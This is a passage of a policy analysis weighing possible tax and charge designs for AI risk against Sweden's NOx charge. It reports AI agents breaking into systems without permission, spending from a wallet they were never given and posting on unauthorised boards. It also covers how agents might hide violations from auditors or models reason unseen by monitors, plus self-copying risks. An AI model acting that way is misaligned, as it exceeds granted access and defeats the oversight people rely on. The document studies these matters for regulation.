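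Faivre and Cen argue that taxing a measurable substitute lets the government act without first settling what counts as AI, or as safe. Tax authorities already hold records on AI companies and employ auditors, so a tax could start before anyone has built reliable safety tests, and the revenue could help pay for those tests. But a tax on a substitute may fall on harmless activity and miss harmful activity. Small differences in definition also matter. A credit for the total amount that developers pay to artists and writers would encourage a few large licensing deals, while a credit for the number of people paid would encourage many small payments.

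Faivre and Cen want a tax meant to change behaviour to have a base that officials can verify, that is close to the harm and that the firm can still reduce. The table checks the main proposals against the five conditions for a charged quantity. The last column shows whether a developer that installs a good safeguard pays less.

| Charged quantity | Scalar | Additive | Continuously metered | Hard to fake | Tracks harm | Does a safeguard lower the bill? |
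|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Loosely | No, it may raise it |
| Data-centre electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No, it may raise it |
| Tokens sold | Yes | Only after conversion | Yes | Partly | Loosely | Rarely |
| Safety spending (as a credit) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the accounts | No | Unclear | Yes, even if it fails |
| Reported incidents | No | No | Only where developers look | No | Partly | Sometimes |
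| Realised damage | Yes, in money | Yes | No | Partly | Closely, but late | Yes, if it prevents a loss the developer expects |

### Training compute and electricity

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. For most language models,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

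An auditor can check this figure against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 130 days, the total is also about 4.5 × 10²⁵. A developer that understated its compute would have to make the false figure match its chip purchases, its electricity bills and often another company's records. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that cloud companies already log how much computing their customers use and whether they are training a model or running one. People can still disagree about whether the total should include, for example, failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

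Lawmakers already use the count because it is fairly reliable. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶, and California's law places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The model in the example would be above the European threshold but below the American ones.

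These laws use compute to decide which developers have duties such as publishing safety plans or reporting serious incidents, and none of them charges per operation. The compute figure only has to identify roughly the right models, because the duties can address safeguards directly. Faivre and Cen call size thresholds brittle, since firms can restructure to stay just below them. A charge per operation would remove the sudden jump in obligations at the threshold, but the operation count would then have to be the only proxy for harm.

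Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is because the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips, matched leading models with a fraction of the computing. A charge on compute would have treated DeepSeek's model as far less dangerous than other models with the same abilities.

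The larger problem is that the charge gives developers no reason to add safeguards. Suppose the rate is $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, so the developer of the model in the example pays $45 million. If it adds a stage of safety training that takes 2% more operations, it pays another $900,000. Faivre and Cen raise a related worry that a tax on every kind of training may lead companies to use other firms' models unchanged, even where further training would be beneficial.

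A compute charge can still reduce harm by making developers train fewer or smaller models, but refunding it in proportion to output would remove much of that effect. Developers that used fewer operations per unit of output would gain money from the others, so the scheme would mainly reward efficiency. This is close to what Bornstein and Bedi want, because they aim to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. They propose tradable permits for computing and discuss allocating them in proportion to output, which works much like a refund. But a developer that runs a safety check after every answer uses more operations per answer, so under either scheme it would pay rivals that skip the check.

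A charge on training would also miss the compute used to run models. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average question to a model with 500 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion questions a day in 2025. At that rate, they would take roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year, or 16 times the training run in the example.

Electricity consumption is the closest substitute to metered stack emissions, and it covers both training and use. Utilities already meter it continuously and have their own reasons to measure it accurately. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. Such a tax suits their example of residents near data centres whose bills rise, but officials would struggle to separate AI from other computing, and companies could move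 their data centres elsewhere.

A tax on electricity use would be almost meaningless as a charge for AI risk. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and they cite a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, OpenAI would pay about $16 million a year, but the tax on an answer that helped someone make a poison would be the same as the tax on a recipe of the same length.

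### Tokens sold

Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the tokens that a model produces for paying customers. They worry that AI will replace workers whose wages provide much of governments' revenue, and they want countries that use AI to share in the proceeds even if the models run elsewhere. Tokens are a sensible tax base for this economic purpose because they roughly track how much work the AI does. If a developer halves the computation needed to write the code for a website, a tax on computing operations falls by half, while a tax on tokens stays the same.

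Tokens are not a standard unit. Each developer splits text into tokens differently, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Irwin and colleagues therefore want separate rates for different families of models. They also describe the tax as a percentage of the customer's bill, such as 10 cents on a dollar's worth of tokens. In that form it is a sales tax, which largely avoids the problem of converting between tokens because officials add up dollars.

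They expect companies to cheat. A developer could report a different division of the same text into tokens, secretly run a cheaper model than the one it claims to be running, or leave out hidden reasoning, which the model writes for itself and the auditor doesn't see. Their plan has three stages:

1. The cloud company that runs the model checks the token count against its own logs.
2. If that fails, the developer pays for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses.
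3. If that fails too, auditors get access to the model's inner workings.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so for now every check would need the third, which companies resist to protect their intellectual property. The cloud company is also an awkward choice of auditor because it earns money from the developer it checks, as the auditors in Gujarat did, and may even be that developer.

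The second stage resembles Sweden's presumptive charge but lacks its most useful feature, an assumed figure far above the average. Because Sweden assumes such high emissions, nearly every plant gains by proving its true figure. If the second stage assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per answer, a developer whose model uses 3,000 can save two-thirds of the tax by making its count impossible to verify.

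Token use is even harder to measure when companies run models on their own computers, because no cloud company keeps a log. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring built into the hardware and an international register of advanced chips. Until such measures exist, a high token tax would encourage businesses to download a published model and run it privately, where the developer can't monitor misuse either.

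Some of the worst incidents of 2026 would have incurred no token tax. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated, so nobody was buying their tokens. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt tokens that businesses use to produce something else, which would leave much of agents' work untaxed.

A charge per token could make models less safe. Refusals are usually short, so the charge would slightly favour models that refuse, including those that refuse harmless requests. Monitors depend on models' written reasoning, but the charge would make that reasoning more expensive, so a developer could save money by training its model to reason without writing the steps down.

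### Safety spending

The remaining tax proposals pay developers for their safety work instead of charging them for their activity. Arbel proposes a tax credit for safety research and another for customers who buy AI products certified as reliable. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50% of safety spending such as researchers' salaries.

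If a researcher earns $400,000, the extra deduction is $200,000. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, that deduction saves the company $42,000, about a tenth of the salary. A company with no taxable profit would save nothing that year. The post ends with doubt that the idea is promising, because it lists more problems than benefits.

Spending is easy to add up, and accountants already check it, but it is hard to decide which spending is for safety. Training models on human feedback grew partly out of safety research, but it also turned them into products that people would pay for. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps them away from criminals and also protects the company's most valuable property. If a company with 1,000 engineers paid $400,000 each moved 100 of them to the safety budget without changing their work, it would save $4.2 million a year.

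Arbel recognises this problem, which he calls "safety-washing". He suggests that the tax agency draw on its experience with research credits, require detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks. Documents can show that people did the work and what it was for, but not how much danger it removed. Using benchmarks to measure that brings back the problems with safety scores.

Spending is also an input. Suppose one developer spends $10 million on safeguards that prevent $100 million of harm, and another spends $50 million to prevent $20 million. If credit is based on spending, the second developer gets five times as much. Sweden would have had a similar problem if it had paid plants to buy cleaning equipment instead of charging them for emissions, since a plant could have bought the equipment and left it switched off.

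With a credit paid from general taxation, unlike a refunded charge, a developer doesn't lose money when a rival becomes safer, so it has less reason to keep a useful technique secret. That makes a credit more attractive for basic research, where the results are hard to measure and the whole industry can use them.

### Reported incidents

Counting incidents seems to avoid the problem of measuring inputs, because an incident is something that went wrong. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. In one, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it.

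Anthropic had published four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Suppose a regulator charged $10 million per reported incident and divided the money equally among OpenAI, Anthropic and a third developer of the same size that had reported none. Each would get back about $77 million. OpenAI would have a net loss of about $113 million, and Anthropic would have a net gain of about $37 million. The third developer would keep its full refund, though it may have reported no incidents because it had never looked for them.

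The number of reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share found × share disclosed

If a developer has 40 incidents, finds half of them and discloses 95% of those, it reports 19. Suppose it then reduces the true number to 30 and improves its monitoring so that it finds 90%. If it still discloses 95% of what it finds, it now reports about 26, and its bill rises by more than a third although its conduct has improved.

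Detection improved in a similar way during 2026. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, but the company found or disclosed them months later. In October it added four cases, all from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). It may therefore report more incidents next year even if its agents behave better.

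Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which records a company searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of records that this search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The first scan gives a rate of about one incident per 47,000 records, and the second about one per 120 million. Both rates describe the same company over much the same period, so a regulator could not use either without specifying which records to count.

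Disclosure also depends on company policy. In September, OpenAI published six cases, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The law required little of this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover these events. A charge per report would therefore have fallen mainly on companies that volunteered the information.

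A regulator could impose large fines for hiding incidents, since outsiders do find some of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers discovered about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki, and that the company had not made the episode public. But a fine for concealment would not apply to a developer that has never searched its records and knows of no incidents to hide, so the regulator would also have to require developers to search.

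The wiki also shows how hard it is to define an incident, since the 17,000 posts could count as one or as thousands. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The published totals also measure different things. OpenAI's 19 cases include many kinds of misbehaviour, while Anthropic's four are all break-ins during tests that one outside partner had built. Anthropic's total leaves out a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported.

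Public registers have the same problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case on two separate scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and one for how much it did to avoid detection. A regulator would need to know how much deception is as bad as a given amount of overreach before it could set a charge. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to classify press reports. One entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), records a warning that the company gave about its own future products. A charge on every entry would penalise OpenAI for giving that warning.

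### Realised damage

A regulator could charge for the damage that incidents cause instead of counting them, so a disaster would incur a larger charge than a minor incident. This is practical for some harms. The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes the harm as economic, and a business can estimate the cost of restoring a database.

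*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines such a charge for harms that are still uncertain. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited number of people. The trial may reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer then decides whether to sell it widely or withdraw it. Each additional user may harm everyone else, and without regulation the developer considers only the harm to itself.

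If the developer and society agree about the risks, a charge equal to the realised damage leads the developer to make the choices society would want, because it expects to pay for all the harm it does to others. This no longer holds if the developer is more optimistic than society, which Guerreiro and colleagues consider the natural assumption.

Suppose a developer can earn $100 million from a system that may cause $2 billion of damage. Society thinks the probability is 10%, so the expected harm is $200 million and the system should stay off the market. The developer thinks the probability is 2%. It expects to pay $40 million and earn $60 million after the charge, so it releases the system.

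Multiplying the charge by five would stop this developer, because it would then expect to pay $200 million. But a developer that shared society's view would expect to pay five times the true expected harm, and might withhold a system worth having. To choose the right multiple, the regulator would have to know what each developer believes.

The regulator could instead charge $200 million in advance, based on society's estimate. In the model, this charge can correct the decision to release the system widely, but not the size of the trial. An optimistic developer overestimates the chance that the trial will show the system is safe, so it values the trial too highly and exposes too many people. A tax could correct for this only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. Asking would not help, because developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

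Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator itself should set the size of the trial and then approve or forbid wider release. They assume a fixed tax per user when they compare their charges with this policy, but note that a tax with sudden jumps could achieve the same result. Such a tax would take all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users, so in practice it would be a limit on user numbers.

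In their model, the developer chooses how many people get the system but can't spend money to make it safer, and that spending is the main thing a refunded charge is supposed to encourage. The same reasoning probably applies to safeguards, though, because a developer that puts the risk at a fifth of society's estimate will see only a fifth of the benefit in reducing it.

Optimism matters less for NOx because plants are charged every year, so a manager who thinks the boiler is cleaner than it is will soon find out. A developer that underestimates the risk of a rare disaster can remain wrong for decades without paying anything. A charge on realised damage therefore works best for frequent losses, such as deleted files, where developers quickly learn what their mistakes cost. Many of those losses fall on paying customers, who can already complain, sue or change supplier.

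A company also can't pay for losses greater than its own worth. If it is worth $50 billion and could cause $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most 5% of the bill, so even with an accurate estimate of the risk, it has far too little reason to be careful. Bornstein and Bedi suggest collecting a deposit beforehand and returning it with interest if the developer's model causes no safety problems within a set period. This would ensure that some money was available, but an optimistic developer would still expect to get the deposit back, and any developer would have a reason to hide problems until the period ended.

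Refunding the money makes little sense in this case, because most of what a developer paid for an AI disaster would go to its competitors, and the people harmed would get nothing from the scheme. Guerreiro and colleagues instead give the revenue to households.

### Why safeguards are harder to meter

Computing, electricity, tokens and researchers' time are easy to measure because buyers and sellers keep records of them. A safeguard that works produces no such record. Two developers can buy the same chips, sell the same number of tokens and employ equally large safety teams, even if only one of their models helps criminals.

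Profits are also well recorded, and Faivre and Cen consider taxing unusually high profits to address the diffuse and catastrophic risks of large models. They point out that such a tax would not distinguish good uses from bad or put a price on any particular harm. It would raise money from the firms that gain most from large models, and that money could pay for inspectors, but a developer's safeguards would not affect how much tax it owed.

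This pattern need not be permanent. Few Swedish plants had any commercial reason to meter NOx before 1992, and the records exist because the state required them. Some AI records, such as the share of a developer's activity that its monitors cover, already lie between the two groups. OpenAI's extension of monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning would raise that share, and a regulator could charge for each unmonitored operation or token, as Sweden charges for missing hours. Compute and token counts would measure how much activity there was to monitor.

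Such a charge would reward a real safeguard, and a developer that searched its records more thoroughly would pay less instead of more. But it would measure only whether a monitor was running, so a developer could cover everything with a cheap monitor that missed most failures. Once all developers had full coverage, the charge would collect nothing and give them no reason to improve.

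## Whether an AI safety measure could be built to meet the conditions

Few Swedish plants metered NOx before the charge gave them a reason to, and officials are still revising the metering rules more than thirty years later. The lack of a good AI safety measure today is therefore weak evidence that one cannot be built.

Optimists can add that an AI agent is in some ways easier to meter than a furnace, because a computer can store every command the agent issues, while gas disperses once it leaves the chimney. Inspectors would only need to read a random sample of the commands. The measurement would not have to be very accurate, since Sweden's charge works with imperfect meters.

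Sceptics can reply that Sweden only had to make firms buy an existing instrument, whereas an AI regulator would have to invent one. NOx already had an agreed unit of measurement, but AI harm does not. AI systems may also learn what inspectors look for, and they change faster than furnaces. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The disasters that worry people most also cannot be measured daily, as emissions can.

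The optimists have the better case for frequent, recognisable misconduct by agents, and the sceptics for catastrophes.

### One hazard instead of "safety"

Sweden chose one pollutant and left the others to separate rules. An AI regulator could likewise choose one kind of misconduct, such as agents entering computer systems without permission. The White House has already asked developers for controls meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A charge would need different wording, such as "without the system owner's permission", because a developer could say that it had expected a break-in.

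Violations of a single rule are similar enough to count, but charging for them would give developers less reason to work on other risks. Safety testing already concentrates on known risks, and such a charge would strengthen this tendency. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for risks that researchers have already verified, and only two test for entirely unforeseen ones.

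### Secret tests held by an outside body

An outside body could write the tests, keep them secret and run them itself. It could stop developers from copying the questions by running each model on its own computers, if developers trusted it with the weights, or by using each question only once. It could draw each year's questions at random from one large pool, so that the tests would be about equally difficult from year to year.

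It could also check whether models recognise the questions as tests. Li and colleagues released software for this that needs only ordinary access to a model. They recommend comparing the tests with real conversations written by the same family of models. In one of their experiments, which model had written a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

Even a perfectly secret test gives only a failure rate on chosen questions, so it is better suited to a pass mark than to a charge per unit. Under a charge, it could serve as a second instrument. If a model did worse on secret tests while its recorded violations fell, the regulator would know to investigate.

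### Records and auditors that a regulator can trust

To count violations in real use, auditors need records that the developer cannot rewrite undetected. One solution is a tamper-evident log, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a record's contents, and changing a single letter produces a different hash. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later hash. If the developer sends the latest hash to the regulator every hour, the regulator can detect any later change to the entries already logged.

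Software outside the agent's control has to write the log, and the log must cover every channel the agent can use, because even an unaltered log can be incomplete. OpenAI's agents used unauthorised message boards for weeks in 2026, and a log that left out network connections would not have shown this.

Work without a proper log should incur a high presumptive charge, like the one for unmetered Swedish plants. An AI regulator could assume that unlogged work produces violations at five times the industry's average rate. Auditors could look for such work by comparing the logs with customers' bills and the computing used, although they still could not audit copies of published models.

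Auditors need the right incentives. The Gujarat experiment suggests a regulator should assign them at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck their work. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to stop AI companies from paying their own auditors, including a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. They think even a small levy could pay for far more auditing than there is now. They do not recommend any one model yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

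### An illustration: violations in a sample of tasks

The following design is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. A firm's agents carry out one billion tasks a year. After the firm has sent in its hashes, the regulator draws 100,000 tasks at random. Auditors examine them and find 20 serious violations, so the estimate for the whole year is

20 × 1,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 200,000

Chance affects this figure. If violations occur independently, a count of 20 gives a 95% range of about 12.2 to 30.9, or 122,000 to 309,000 violations a year.

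Suppose the charge is $1,000 per estimated violation, so the firm owes $200 million. The industry averages 150 violations per million tasks, which makes the refund 15 cents per task. The firm gets back $150 million and pays $50 million net. If the firm is too small to affect the industry average much, the 95% range for its net result runs from a gain of $28 million to a loss of $159 million. Sampling error alone could therefore give a net gain to a firm that should pay.

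A larger sample reduces the error. The table is based on the assumptions that auditors take half an hour per task, cost $100 an hour, and find violations at the same rate.

| Tasks sampled | Violations found | 95% range for the year | Cost of auditing | Charge for each violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 122,000–309,000 | $5m | $10m |
| 500,000 | 100 | 163,000–243,000 | $25m | $2m |
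| 1,000,000 | 200 | 173,000–230,000 | $50m | $1m |

The smallest sample costs 2.5% of the firm's charge, close to the 2% that the Swedish agency keeps to cover its costs. Preventing one violation saves the firm an average of $1,000 however small the sample is, so sampling error does not weaken the incentive.

As the last column shows, each violation found in the smallest sample represents 10,000 violations and costs the firm $10 million. The firm would have good reason to dispute every finding, and a dishonest auditor could sell a favourable one for far more than a year's pay. A larger sample is therefore worth paying for even if the regulator can tolerate the random error.

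The firm's own monitor could make an estimate from a small sample more precise. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of tasks, and those tasks contain 80% of the violations. If auditors examine 10,000 flagged tasks and 90,000 others, the standard error falls from about 22% of the estimate to 12%. Because auditors sample both groups, a better monitor makes the estimate more precise without raising it on average, so the design does not penalise a firm for improving its monitor.

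#### Who decides what a violation is

A customer might ask an agent to repair a website, and the agent might use a password it finds in a file to open the customer's payroll database. Auditors may disagree about whether the request permitted this. A public panel could settle such cases and publish its reasons, so that later auditors would follow the same rule. Firms would still go to court when $10 million depended on the answer. The Swedish Act provides for such disputes by requiring the environmental agency to have a representative who speaks for the public in court.

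Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly counted one harmless task in 10,000 as a violation, they would add about ten violations to the 20 real ones. A second auditor can easily check every reported violation because there are so few. Missed violations are harder to find. Swedish operators test their meters with a gas of known concentration, and the regulator could similarly add known violations to the sample. If auditors found 160 of 200 planted violations, the regulator would multiply their count of real violations by 1.25. This works only if the planted violations are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

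Checking whether an action was permitted also does not measure how serious a violation is. Opening a payroll file and shutting down a hospital's computers would each cost $1,000. The regulator could set separate rates for a few classes of violation, but the rarest classes would hardly ever appear in the sample.

#### Whether an agent can hide one

Agents would gain little from recognising tests, because the auditors would examine real work and choose it only after it was finished. Any of an agent's work could be audited, so an agent that behaved well whenever an audit was possible would have to behave well all the time.

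An agent could still make a violation look like ordinary work, and human auditors might miss it, as automated monitors sometimes do. If outsiders reported break-ins missing from the logs, the regulator could reject the logs and apply the presumptive charge.

Customers' privacy is another obstacle, because auditors would have to read confidential work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could read sensitive material on the company's premises, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. But a summary might leave out the step that broke the rule.

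#### Whether a firm can inflate its refund

Splitting tasks would be easy and profitable. If the firm divided every task in two, its agents would do the same work and commit the same violations, but its refund would double to $300 million. It would then gain $100 million instead of paying $50 million.

If the regulator based the refund on total hours of work, a firm could not increase it by splitting tasks. Auditors could estimate those hours by judging how long a skilled person would need for each task in a sample. Even if the standard deviation of task length were three times the average, a sample of 100,000 tasks would give the average to within about 1%. Mistakes in judging the hours would cause a larger error. A firm could also have its agents do useless work, so only work that customers pay for should earn a refund.

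Violations, by contrast, should count wherever they occur, including in internal use and in evaluations, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

#### What the sample misses

The design does not measure the risk of catastrophe. If no agent tries to copy itself to outside computers in any of the 100,000 tasks, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000 by the 3/n rule, or 30,000 attempts a year. Even a complete count of such attempts would not show how likely one was to end in disaster.

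For frequent violations, the design could come fairly close to meeting the conditions. It produces a count that regulators can add across firms, and every logged task has a chance of being counted. It is weakest on the completeness of the logs and the definition of a violation.

### Estimates of expected harm

For rarer harms, a regulator could charge for what experts expect to happen. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose dividing a risk into steps and asking experts about each one. For cyberattacks, the calculation is

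expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 200 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success per attempt and $1 million of damage per success, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 50%, the total becomes $506 million, of which $406 million is attributed to AI. If it raises each by 25%, the total is $244 million, of which $144 million is attributed to AI. A modest disagreement about each factor therefore changes the harm attributed to AI almost threefold.

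*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack. The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help, and nine agreed. For one kind of attack, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, each expert gave about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. Such a study takes weeks or months, so for the other eight kinds the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts.

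For the ransomware attack, Claude's estimates of probabilities differed from the human panel's by no more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the factors were multiplied, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. A developer might owe $20 million based on Claude's estimates and $200 million based on the human panel's. In some cases, Claude also gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system, so a developer could have reduced its bill by making its model more dangerous.

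The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could see where they disagreed, and that does not make them suitable for calculating a charge. Using Claude for the estimates would also create a conflict of interest, because its developer would be one of the companies paying.

These estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so a developer that added good safeguards would not lower its estimate. The charge formula would need another factor for the share of attackers that the safeguards stop. Secret tests could help estimate that share, but a determined attacker might try for longer than the testers did or switch to another model.

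Experts disagree more about risks that have no past cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, found that they disagreed most about the severity of extreme outcomes. Past cases can partly anchor an estimate for cybercrime, but there are none for misalignment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) presents survey data in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a charge based on the mean would be more than three times one based on the median. Neither figure measures how much of the risk comes from one developer in one year.

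Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question. The middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If so, a regulator could learn little from their agreement about whether the figure is right.

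Insurers have a stronger reason to be accurate, since they lose money if they set premiums too low and lose customers if they set them too high. A regulator could require developers to buy insurance and base the charge on the premium, which is a single sum in dollars. However, the premium for a policy that pays up to $1 billion doesn't reflect losses above that amount. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some insurers would rather not cover these risks.

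### A few broad grades

If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a regulator might as well divide risks into a few broad grades. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and others that sorts risks into bands spanning whole orders of magnitude. With four grades, a regulator could charge $1 million for the lowest and $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion for the next three.

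Broad grades make small improvements, whether cosmetic or real, financially worthless to most firms. A developer that halves its risk without changing grade saves nothing, while one near a boundary would have up to $900 million at stake and would fight over its grade. Grades therefore work better for deciding who needs a licence or more frequent audits than for setting charges. Aviation regulators, for example, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours and do not sell permission to exceed that limit.

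European rules do not yet produce comparable risk estimates. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words. If one developer reported that a harm was unlikely but severe, and another reported a 2% probability, a regulator could not average the two.

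### Charging every firm for the total

Some pollution has no chimney. Fertiliser washes off many farms into the same lake, and nobody can measure what each farm contributes. Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging each polluter according to the pollution in the lake as a whole. In its simplest form, each one pays

t·(X − X*)

where X is the measured total, X* is the target and t is the rate. If the total is below the target, each polluter receives money instead. A farm that prevents one kilogram of pollution saves t, just as it would if it had its own meter.

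For AI, X could be the number of break-ins by AI agents that the owners of computer systems report. Suppose there are four developers, the target is 1,000 break-ins, and the rate is $1 million per break-in. If owners report 1,100, each developer pays $100 million. If one developer prevents 50 of those break-ins, all four save $50 million each.

With this approach, a regulator of AI needs no access to developers' logs. Having few developers also helps, because each one noticeably affects the total. Unlike under a refunded charge, developers would gain by sharing safety techniques, since a rival's improvement would lower everyone's bill.

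But the money cannot go back to the same firms in proportion to output. Ignore the target and suppose that each of n firms pays t·X. The fund then contains n·t·X, and a firm with a share s of output gets back that share, so

net payment = t·X·(1 − n·s)

If the firms are equal, s is 1/n and the net payment is always zero, so no firm has any reason to reduce harm. A firm with an above-average share would earn more when the total rose. Segerson's charge is therefore incompatible with an output-based refund.

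The charge also has practical problems. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would owe the same $100 million as the largest developer, unless the regulator gave it a lower rate, which would weaken its incentive. A careful developer would pay for break-ins by a careless rival's agents, and all four developers would pay for break-ins by copies of models from countries outside the scheme. Investigators would still have to tell AI agents from human hackers. For catastrophes, X would stay at zero until the harm had already happened. A low charge could supplement audits for harms that outsiders can see, but could not replace them.

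### Who could do this in late 2026

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies made the underlying commitments in September, in an accord that President Trump called "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

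Avani Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about these omissions. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the old system in Gujarat.

Auditors' access is the larger obstacle. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. In January 2026, the best practice reached only the lowest, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors usually worked under private contracts, and companies could influence when they tested, what they examined and what they published. The second level, which Brundage and colleagues consider a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers, would give auditors more internal information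 and let them rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was feasible yet. A regulator could probably begin sampling tasks with access at the second level, but it could not be sure that the logs were complete.

There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluations of the most capable AI systems. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Checking a sample of 100,000 tasks at half an hour each would take about 30 people working for a year. Doing this for six companies would take about 180 people, not counting rechecks, though many of them would not need to be AI researchers.

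Governments have some access of their own. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements could support secret tests, but testing a model is different from sampling the work its agents do for customers. The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign it to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, but Meta had not signed by January.

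No existing AI oversight body has all the powers of the Swedish agency, which can reject a plant's readings, substitute a higher figure and collect the charge. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. It could assign auditors and recheck their work, but it would need a law authorising it to impose charges.

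The six companies could begin part of the work without a law. They have promised to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. If those standards required complete, tamper-evident logs of what agents do, auditors could start publishing sampled violation rates before any money depended on those rates.
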